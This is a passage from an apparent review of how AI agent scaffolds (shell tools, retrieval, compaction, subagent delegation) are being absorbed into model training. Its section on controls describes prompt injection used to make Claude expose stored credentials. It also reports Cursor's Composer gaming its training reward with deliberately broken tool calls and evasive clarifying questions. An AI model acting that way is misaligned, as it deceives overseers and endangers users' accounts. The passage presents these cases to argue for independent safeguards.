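| Shell and catalogue | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The shell did better than the catalogue partly because it can run any code, not just the functions someone thought to include. Mak and colleagues wrote the company's catalogue of 60 functions themselves, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. The last two rows are better evidence about the models. When a model already had a shell, adding the purpose-built functions made no detectable difference to its scores. The shell alone also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than the catalogue alone, in part because one command can repeat an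 operation many times. Mak and colleagues still recommend a fixed catalogue, called from programs, where security rules don't allow a model to run arbitrary code.

Models also use the shell when they have alternatives. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran open Qwen and Gemma models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which also has dedicated tools for reading and editing files. The models relied heavily on the shell for software issues and terminal work, but also relied on the dedicated tools.

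*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) reports a clearer preference for the shell in everyday use. Coding agents now use it for reading, editing and searching, which they once did with dedicated tools. Only months earlier, Schmid had argued that agents should avoid reading and editing files through the shell, because a careless command could corrupt a file or fill the context window. Schmid rebuilt an agent with only a shell and an image viewer and found that it did about as well as one with separate file tools, though the article gives no scores.

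One of Schmid's examples suggests that models can now write checks like the one Yang and colleagues had to build into SWE-agent's editing command in 2024. To rename a variable across four files, the model writes a short Python script that first counts how often each old piece of code appears. If any count is wrong, the script stops before changing anything. Otherwise, it makes all the changes, and further commands check the code for errors and run the tests. The scaffold in Schmid's agent still cuts long outputs, reports whether a command succeeded and blocks forbidden actions. The agent also needs the image viewer, because a shell can save a screenshot but can only return text.

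Some evaluators have kept the dedicated tools. Epoch AI's version of *SWE-bench Verified* gives models a text editor and a tool for applying patches as well as a shell. Epoch AI says it chose these tools because they come from the two leading providers of coding models and have changed little over several generations.

Not every recent model recovers well from failed calls. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 failed in 95.4% of its 2,757 attempts to edit files on one set of data tasks when its reasoning was switched off. It often retried without fixing the problem, and one session lasted 786 turns. It averaged 108.8 turns per task, compared with 18.0 when its reasoning was on. The same weights can apparently recover much better when the model reasons about the error before trying again.

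A preference for the shell can also lead a model to skip the work a user wanted. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. When an agent also had a shell but no guidance on using it, it tended to find an answer there and stop without carrying out the task in the visible application. *MyPCBench* therefore instructed the OpenAI and Qwen agents to use the shell only for reading and calculating. Anthropic's agent kept a steady mix of shell and screen actions without that instruction.

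## Retrieval: what moved into the model and what stayed in the library

A retrieval scaffold supplies facts that a language model lacks or can't recall. It also supplies the skill of finding them, which means deciding when to search, what to search for, which results to read and when to stop. Training can transfer one without the other. For example, Zhao and colleagues' legal model kept citing past cases after it lost access to the case bank. Since 2020, models have absorbed most of the skill but a much smaller share of the facts. How many facts a model holds depends largely on its size.

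### The 2020 pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the classic method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A second network did the same for the question. The program then scored every passage z against the question x:

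p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Here d(z) and q(x) are the two embeddings, and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The program took the five or ten best passages and joined each one to the question. A 400-million-parameter model, the generator, then produced an answer y, whose probability was a weighted average over the passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

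Later systems usually paste all the passages into one prompt.

The program searched once for every question, using the question itself as the query, whether or not the generator needed the results. If the passages were useless, the generator could not request others. Even so, the pipeline correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval.

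Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could replace the system's facts without retraining it. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built an index from Wikipedia at each date. With the matching index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 ones. With the indexes swapped, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 ones.

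### Learning to search

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and save quotations. GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so it learned to use them by imitating people who had used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions. People also compared pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learned from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer.

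In the best version, the program generated 64 answers and the second model picked one. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The model had learned to search, but it still relied on the program and the second model. People preferred the answer picked from 64 to a single attempt 68% of the time. The program also cleared the context after every command and gave the model a written summary of where it was.

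Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, did without human demonstrations. Their prompt tells the model that it can search as often as it likes by writing a query between two markers. When the model closes a query, the program pauses it, inserts the three closest Wikipedia passages and lets it continue, until it answers or reaches a limit. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for searching. Training increases

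E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R) )

where r is the reward, R is the search engine, π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The main runs used PPO and, as in ReTool, left the retrieved text out of the loss.

| Qwen2.5-7B, exact matches (%) | Mostly single-fact questions (3 sets) | Questions combining facts (4 sets) | All seven sets |
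|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 22.7 | 14.6 | 18.1 |
| Untrained, one automatic search (RAG) | 44.2 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| Untrained, prompted to run its own searches | 24.2 | 17.9 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Same, with retrieved text left in the loss | 44.9 | 26.5 | 34.3 |

Before training, the model did much worse when it ran its own searches than when the program ran one for it. After training, it beat the automatic search by 12.7 points overall and by 16.1 on questions that combine facts, where a single search on the original wording often misses some of them. It also searched more as training went on. Part of the gain came from learning to phrase answers so that they match exactly, which training on such questions teaches even without search. Reinforcement learning without search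 raised the average by 9.5 points. In a comparison using the same questions, training with search added another 15.5.

The results depend somewhat on the details of the recipe. With GRPO instead of PPO, the same base model reached only 35.0%. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar project, used GRPO and also gave the model no examples of reasoning to imitate.

### Searching the web and searching files

Deep-research agents use the same skill on the live web, where a question can take dozens of searches. Basic web tools put whole pages into the model's context, and most of that text is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that letting the model filter its results with code raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp from 45.3% to 61.6%, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6's from 33.3% to 46.6%. The gains were about seven points on DeepsearchQA,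 where each question has many right answers. Across both tests, the models took in 24% less text, although Opus 4.6 cost more to run, probably because it wrote so much code.

In April 2026, Anthropic cited the BrowseComp result as an example of a decision moving from the scaffold to the model. However, both conditions used the same weights, so the 16.3-point gain came from adding a place to run code to the scaffold. To show that training had instilled the skill, Anthropic would need to run older models in both conditions. Opus 4.6 scored higher still with a fuller scaffold, reaching 83.7% working alone and 86.6% with several agents, after Anthropic corrected for runs that reached the answer by unintended routes.

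Some coding agents have gone further and dropped the index. Early versions of Claude Code used a database of embeddings, but its creator, Boris Cherny, said that letting the model search the files itself was simpler and worked better (cited in AI Engineer, 2026). Claude Code now lists directories, opens files and looks for exact text with grep, a standard shell command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) explains that an index can't keep up when thousands of engineers are changing the code, so it may return a function that someone renamed two weeks ago. Embeddings also suit some tasks poorly. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) gives the example of finding a class's parent class, which requires an exact name rather than a similar passage.

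Grep can work outside code too. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared it with embeddings on 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep was generally more accurate, but scores depended heavily on which scaffold the model ran in, even with the same chat data.

An index still helps in many cases. Cursor, a rival coding tool, kept its embeddings and measured an average gain of about 12.5% from them. AI Engineer relays that figure from a speaker whose company sells search databases. On very large collections, grep returns many irrelevant matches and listing the files can stall the agent, so *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) adds relevance ranking back to guide the search. Anthropic itself advises teams with large codebases to connect a language server, a program that tracks where each function is defined and used. Without one, a search for a common function name may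 return thousands of matches, and Claude fills its context working out which one matters.

### Facts in the weights

Models also store a great many facts, and larger models store more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 16 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the references against databases. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 and fitted the formula

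quality = σ( α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ )

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. Size and topic alone explained 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues suggest that networks store facts in overlapping patterns that interfere with each other. A fact stands out more if it appears often in training, and a bigger network has less interference.

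Ten times more parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in three of the four model families, while ten times more publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08. At those rates, a model would need roughly ten times the parameters to do as well on a topic with a thousandth of the literature.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 201 models on facts that can't be worked out by reasoning. Knowledge still rose with the logarithm of parameter count, across generations and developers. Search-R1, by contrast, taught a 7-billion-parameter model to search without adding parameters. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate of about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model of that size would hold a little under two gigabytes of facts.

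A model can also store a fact and fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four separate questions without the article, two of them reversed. A model might know where Oasis played their first show, for example, but fail the reversed question of which band played its first show at that club.

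The leading models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts. So for some facts, a search may only help the model recall something it has already stored, and reasoning can sometimes do the same. The test counts a fact as stored after one success but as known only after four. Developers train models heavily on Wikipedia, so facts from even its least visited pages are probably easier to recall than most obscure facts.

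Recall is worse on harder material. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts with more than one verified account. Open models with under 10 billion parameters gave a complete answer 5.5% of the time on average, and the best open model with over a trillion did so 52.4% of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models without search on difficult questions from fields such as law, medicine and software. In March 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 56%, for Gemini 3 Pro. By November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has the easiest questions removed. Models have also become better at declining questions they can't answer. In late 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't answer correctly,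 it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise mostly declines. This also helps with search, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up.

Stored knowledge also helps a model search better. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

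No model can recall what was never in its training data, such as a company's private files or this morning's news. Claude Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so it has to look up anything more recent. The 2020 system likewise needed a new index to name the leaders of 2018.

### Whether a long context window replaces retrieval

Many leading models can now take in a million tokens, so developers can sometimes skip retrieval and paste in everything. This works best when the material fits and the answer depends on much of it. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises LaRA, a 2025 comparison of the two approaches across 11 models. Models were better at reasoning and at comparing parts of a document when they had the full text, but better at declining to answer when they used retrieval and the text didn't contain the answer. *When Retrieval Succeeds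 and Fails* (2025) favours long context when the evidence is spread evenly across documents, and retrieval when it is sparse.

Models use long texts less well than the size of their context windows suggests. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that leading models are nearly perfect at finding one sentence planted in a long text. But it cites tests in which accuracy drops sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information is only implied, and others in which models fail to combine evidence from different places. Anthropic's BrowseComp result also suggests that more text isn't always better, since both models did better when they read less of each page. The long-document tests mostly predate the models of late 2026, so accuracy may now drop at a different length.

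Cost is another reason to keep retrieval. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes studies in which reading the full source was sometimes more accurate, but retrieval was much cheaper and nearly as accurate when the system read the full text only for questions that needed it. Many collections will also never fit in a model's context window. The Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues indexed in 2020 contain about 2.1 billion words, nearly 3,000 times what a million-token window holds.

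## Planning, memory and delegation on long tasks

A long task can outgrow the context window even if the agent never opens a large document, because its own commands and their results pile up. The agent then needs to split the job into stages, carry its progress from one window to the next and perhaps share the work among several copies of the model. Developers were building scaffolds to do this by 2023, but models have only recently begun to do it themselves.

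AutoGPT, an open-source program that became popular in spring 2023, called GPT-4 in a loop and relied on it to break a goal into steps, save notes to files and start helper agents. The models of the time couldn't do this reliably. McAteer attributes the failures to compounding errors, since an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and fix its mistakes. But even GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, often failed to recover from a bad edit in SWE-agent's 2024 tests.

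Coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot then went back to keeping a person in charge of each step. McAteer cites a test by the research company Answer.AI in which Devin, an agent meant to work alone, succeeded on only about 15% of tasks.

### Anthropic's resets and sprints

Anthropic's engineers have described how they removed two such functions from a scaffold over three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, one agent turned a specification into a task list and another built one feature at a time. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behavior the engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. So the engineers had the scaffold clear the context window and start a new agent from a handoff note. These resets made the scaffold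 more complicated and added tokens and delay to every run.

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, largely lacked the habit, according to Anthropic's account of the application-building experiments, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the habit as gone. The engineer dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction, but still had the generator work in short "sprints". The engineer removed the sprints too with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Harness design for long-running application development* gives the times and costs of the two later builds.

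| Model | When the context fills | How the scaffold divides the work | Time and cost of one build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reset, with a handoff note | One feature at a time, from a task list | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Compaction | Ten sprints | 6 hours, $200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Compaction | No sprints | 3 hours 50 minutes, $124.70 |

The first build was a game maker and the second a music studio, where the evaluator also ran less often. The second build's lower cost therefore doesn't show how much the engineer saved by removing the sprints. In that build, three rounds of building cost nearly $114, evaluation about $10, and the planner, which the engineer had kept, only 46 cents.

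The engineer thinks the assumptions built into a scaffold "can quickly go stale as models improve". The sequence fits this view, but it comes from engineers' observations, not a controlled trial. The account includes no repeated runs and no comparison of the two Opus models on the same application with and without sprints.

Removing the sprints is better evidence of absorption than removing the resets. Without sprints, Opus 4.6 had to organise over two hours of building that the scaffold would previously have divided up. The resets compensated for a bad habit, so they became unnecessary once a model lacked the habit, and Opus 4.5 didn't have to learn anything that the resets had supplied.

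### Learning what to keep

Compaction has remained in the scaffold, but models have become better at using it. Anthropic gave three models the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a web-search test. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how large its budget for continuing past its context window, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Models have also become better at writing notes for themselves. After 14,000 steps in a Pokémon game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town, and two of its 31 note files covered almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organised files, which included lessons from its own failures.

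These comparisons don't separate the effects of better notes from those of better searching or playing. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of summaries by keeping one model as the agent and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, resolved 50.5% of software issues with its own summaries, 55.5% with those of a stronger Qwen model and 49.0% with those of a weaker one. A poor summary can leave out a file path or an error message that the agent needs later.

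OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction. OpenAI observed the model working on single tasks for more than 24 hours, but did not publish the training method.

In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush of Cursor explain that the company's Composer model summarises its context during training whenever the context reaches a set length, then continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, so it trains the summaries as well as the work itself.

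Training replaced a large part of the scaffold's prompt. Cursor compared the trained model with a carefully tuned prompt that was thousands of tokens long, had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and produced summaries of about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's internal benchmark, the trained model's summaries halved the errors that compaction caused.

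In one case, an early version of Composer had to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. It solved the problem in 170 turns, at one point summarizing more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary covered the goal, what the model had built, the errors it had fixed, the remaining problem (the game still produced no picture) and what to try next. If each turn had the 95% success rate supposed for AutoGPT's steps, and the model could not recover from mistakes, the chance of completing all 170 would be about 1 in 6,000.

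### An open recipe for compaction

Li and colleagues' method is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. During a software task, a program counts the tokens in the agent's context. When fewer than 10,240 remain, the program prompts the model to summarise the goal, the completed actions, the unresolved errors and the likely next steps. It then rebuilds the context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two exchanges. This can happen up to three times per attempt. Each attempt gets one reward at the end, based on whether the solution is correct. The summaries are not scored separately, because a hand-designed score might miss details the agent later needs.

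Each stretch of work between compactions is a separate training example. If the training program simply put the final reward at the end of every stretch, an early summary would get as much credit as if success had come right after it. Li and colleagues correct for this with

A = (γλ)ᴺ × A_local

A_local is a token's advantage calculated within its own stretch, and N is the number of trained tokens after that stretch. The constants γ and λ are at or just below 1, so tokens further from the outcome get less credit. Without the correction, the larger of the two models scored 63.0% on software issues instead of 66.4%.

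The method was tested on 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Every model in the table could use compaction during the tests.

| Tasks solved (%) | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
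| Trained without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with compaction, summaries not rewarded | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Trained with compaction, summaries rewarded | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Rewarding the summaries added less than two points on SWE-bench (three or four issues), but more on Terminal-Bench. Training without a scaffold component can evidently make a model worse at using it. Before training, compaction raised GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 50.5%. After ordinary reinforcement learning in a single window, turning compaction on lowered the score from 52.5% to 48.2%.

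Li and colleagues' model learned to work well with compaction, but it still depends on it to some extent. When GLM-4.5-Air ran in one 160,000-token window without compaction, the version trained with compaction scored 61.8% on SWE-bench, while a version trained in a window of that size scored 64.0%. The compaction-trained version did better on Terminal-Bench, though, and Li and colleagues conclude only that the gains don't consistently carry over to running without compaction.

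A single reward at the end is a weak signal about any one summary, because so many later actions also affect the outcome. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, added a more direct one. After a good summary, the agent should act much as it would have with the full history, so they measure

D = Σ KL( p(· | m, s) ‖ p(· | h, s) )

Here h is the full history, m is the shortened context with the summary in it, and s is everything the agent has written and read since. The sum covers the tokens of the agent's actions up to the next compaction. Training rewards summaries that make D small, and also moves the agent's predictions, token by token, towards those of a copy that can still read the full history. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' self-distillation, but the deleted history takes the place of the scaffold's prompt.

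Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a 32,000-token window. Their method scored 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for GRPO using the same compaction. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, it scored 62.8%, compared with 58.2%. The second gain is only about seven questions out of 150. Rewarding the summaries without the token-by-token training lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.5 points, so the summaries alone can't account for the improvement. GRPO with a 128,000-token window and no compaction still did best, with 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus.

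In all three published methods, the model learns what to keep, while the scaffold still uses a token count to determine when to compact. Compaction also loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless a program has stored it. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a complete log outside the context window so that Claude can reread earlier events.

### Training a model to delegate

An agent can also save space in its context window by giving parts of the job to subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own windows. The agent that hands out the work is called the orchestrator. Among the commercial systems covered in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi is the only one whose developer, Moonshot AI, has disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

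The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains the method. The model gets tools for creating subagents and assigning them tasks. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator. Training both at once would make it hard to assign credit, since the final answer can be right even when a subagent has failed. The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

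The last term, r_perf, scores the result. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. This also encourages it to launch subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, leaving r_perf as the only reward.

Moonshot also limits each attempt by its "critical steps":

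critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main + maxᵢ S_sub,i )

The step count for each stage adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. Adding a fourth subagent with a new task doesn't lower the count, but splitting the 40-step task between two subagents, at 20 steps each, lowers it to 21. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but the training tasks include broad web searches and large batches of downloads, which a single agent would struggle to finish within the limit.

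The finished system can run up to 100 subagents and make 1,500 tool calls. It raised Kimi K2.5's score on BrowseComp from 60.6% to 78.4%, and on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, from 72.7% to 79.0%. It also reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

Much of the BrowseComp gain probably comes from having more usable context. A single agent whose scaffold discarded the history when the context filled up scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, the single agent's history was not discarded this way, and any task that overran its context counted as a failure, according to Kimi's launch post. These comparisons use the trained model throughout, so they measure the gain from having subagents in the scaffold. The evidence that training improved the delegation itself is a graph in which accuracy and the number of subagents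 working at once both rise during training.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators in one shared scaffold. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but averaged 32.8 across eight kinds of task, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. Kimi also didn't save the most time, because running many subagents doesn't help if they repeat work or wait for each other. It ranked second from last on wide searches and third from last on batch downloads, both of which resemble tasks it had trained on.

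The shared scaffold differed from Kimi's own in ways that may explain this. The orchestrator couldn't use tools itself, as it can in Kimi's scaffold, and the subagents were smaller models from several companies instead of versions of Kimi. Kimi may have learned to delegate in a way that works best with Moonshot's scaffold. Most of the models had more trouble combining the subagents' results than dividing up the work.

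## What has stayed outside the weights, and why

A model trained for compaction writes better summaries, but a program still handles the rest of compaction. Most of the functions covered so far have split similarly, with the model now making the decisions and the scaffold still doing some of the work. Functions stay outside the weights for four main reasons, some of which are likely to last much longer than others.

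| Why it stays outside | Examples | What a model can still absorb |
|---|---|---|
| The network can't supply it | Running code, live and private data, records of past sessions | When to use it and what to request |
| It is only useful if it is independent of the model | Permissions, credentials, audit logs, outside checks | How to work within the limits |
| It changes faster than developers retrain | A codebase under development, one user's preferences | Habits that suit most users |
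| It takes more computation than the model can do | Long searches | The search itself, given a larger model or a longer chain of thought |

### Execution, data and records

A program outside the model has to run the model's code or fetch a web page, even when users never see that program. Chase (2026), in *Your harness, your memory*, points out that the web search built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs isn't part of the model. A small scaffold behind the API runs the search and returns the results, just as a developer's own scaffold would.

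The log of a session also has to be kept outside the model, because the session can't recover from a failure without it. In the first version of its Managed Agents service, Anthropic kept the agent's loop, its workspace and its session log in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then separated the three. Now, if the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If the workspace fails, the loop reports this to Claude as a tool error, and Claude decides whether to try again in a new workspace.

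### Controls that must not depend on the model

Developers can train a model not to read passwords or delete files without permission, but this protection is only as reliable as the model's behaviour. An attacker can try to change that behaviour, for example through prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

Anthropic's single container held the credentials for other services alongside the code that Claude wrote and ran. An attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the credentials to where Claude's code can't reach them. Narrowing the credentials' permissions instead would have assumed that Claude could do little with limited ones, and "Claude is getting increasingly smart". For a code repository, a setup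 program uses the credential to copy the files and configure the connection, so Claude can fetch and send changes without handling the credential. For other tools, Claude sends its request to a separate program, which takes the credential from a vault and makes the call.

Most scaffold components make up for something the model does badly, so they become less necessary as models improve. But the case for keeping credentials separate from the model gets stronger, because a more capable model could do more damage with a stolen credential. Audit logs also need to be independent of the model, since a log the model wrote would only be its own account of what it did.

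*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) gives two examples from Cursor of why outside checks matter. Cursor trained Composer on users' reactions to its work, and the training program originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward. If Composer had been responsible for that monitoring, the same training could have distorted it too.

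### Information that changes between training runs

Updating a model's weights requires training infrastructure and risks damaging what the model already knows. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) adds that every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Most developers therefore leave the weights unchanged for months and use the scaffold to supply anything newer.

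Retraining can be faster than that, however. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version and deploys it. In a live comparison, this raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%.

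These are modest gains from a huge amount of data, and they concern behaviour that many users want. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress takes large batches to see. Such a signal couldn't teach Composer that one customer renamed a function this morning. All customers also share the same weights, so training on one customer's private information could expose it to the others. For individual facts, the main obstacles may be the number of examples training needs and the shared weights, more than the time between updates.

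### Searches that exceed the model's capacity

Gai and colleagues give the most precise account of a computational limit. They study directed graph reachability, the problem of finding a route along one-way roads from a starting town, s, to a destination, t.

Checking for a single road is easy. The map can be stored as a table A, where A_uv is 1 if a road leads from town u to town v and 0 otherwise. A circuit can compare u and v with every pair of towns at once and output the entry for the pair that matches. A bigger map needs a wider circuit, but not a deeper one. The problems that such circuits can solve form the complexity class AC⁰.

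Finding a route is harder because the roads worth checking depend on earlier results. The scaffold handles this with a breadth-first search. It keeps one list of all visited towns and another of those just reached. In each round, it queries the model about every road from a newly reached town to an unvisited one, then adds any towns it finds to both lists. It stops when a round finds nothing new, and a route exists if t is among the visited towns. With N towns, this takes at most N² queries and about 3N bits of notes. A map of 1,000 towns can take up to a million trivial queries.

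A student model without the scaffold has to work out the answer from the whole map. Gai and colleagues prove that, if NL ⊄ TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can do this for every map, even with a chain of thought of length

T(n) = ⌈c log₂(n + 1)⌉

Here n is the length of the encoded map and c is any constant. TC⁰ circuits are like AC⁰ circuits but can also take majority votes among their inputs. Earlier work had shown that a transformer of this kind, with standard limits on its numerical precision, can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. NL is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a guessing machine whose working memory grows only logarithmically with the input. The machine may guess at each step, and it answers yes if at least one sequence of guesses succeeds.

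The proof relies on route-finding being as hard as any problem in NL. For any such problem, each possible state of the machine that solves it becomes a town, and each legal move becomes a road. The machine can succeed exactly when there is a route from its starting state to an accepting one. An AC⁰ circuit can construct this map, so a transformer that solved route-finding would give TC⁰ circuits for every problem in NL, which would contradict the assumption.

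A short chain of thought doesn't help, because there are too few possible ones. With an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, their number is roughly

|Σ|^(c log₂(n + 1)) = (n + 1)^(c log₂|Σ|)

which is only polynomial in n. A circuit can therefore check all of them in parallel, which adds just two layers. For a map of 1,000 towns, n is about a million. With two symbols and c = 1, the chain would have 20 symbols and about a million possible versions.

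For longer chains, the number of possibilities grows too quickly for this argument to work. Gai and colleagues cite research showing that a long enough chain of thought can carry out standard algorithms, including graph search. For maps of practical size, we can therefore conclude little from the theorem about reasoning models that write tens of thousands of tokens.

### What small students failed to learn

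The experiments cover cases that the theorem doesn't. Gai and colleagues first trained transformers with 680,000 parameters on two tasks. One was to write strings of 64 brackets, of four kinds, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid.

The trained models ran in two scaffolds. In the first, used on both tasks, a verifier estimates before and after each step how likely the model is to finish correctly, and the program tends to undo steps that lower this estimate. The second, used only on Sokoban, is A* search. It keeps a queue of positions and always explores the one with the lowest sum of moves so far and distance left to push the box. From each position, it considers only the two moves the model rates most likely. The A* scaffold solved 99% of ordinary test puzzles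 and 98% of a set with more puzzles that have long solutions.

The researchers then trained students of the same size on written records of these searches. Students trained from scratch did worse than the original model without a scaffold. Students that started from the original model did about as well as it and far worse than the scaffold. Training on 20 times as many records made almost no difference. Larger students did better, and on Sokoban the largest outperformed the verifier scaffold. No student matched the A* scaffold, though the gap narrowed from 65 percentage points for the smallest student to 13 for the largest.

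A simpler scaffold was easier to learn. On the bracket task, Gai and colleagues tried one that deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier detects a mistake, then has the model write them again. A same-size student roughly matched the scaffold on familiar strings, though the original model already got 94.7% of those right without it. On strings with an unfamiliar mix of brackets, the original model scored 65.0%, the best students about 68%, and the scaffold with a perfect verifier 87.3%.

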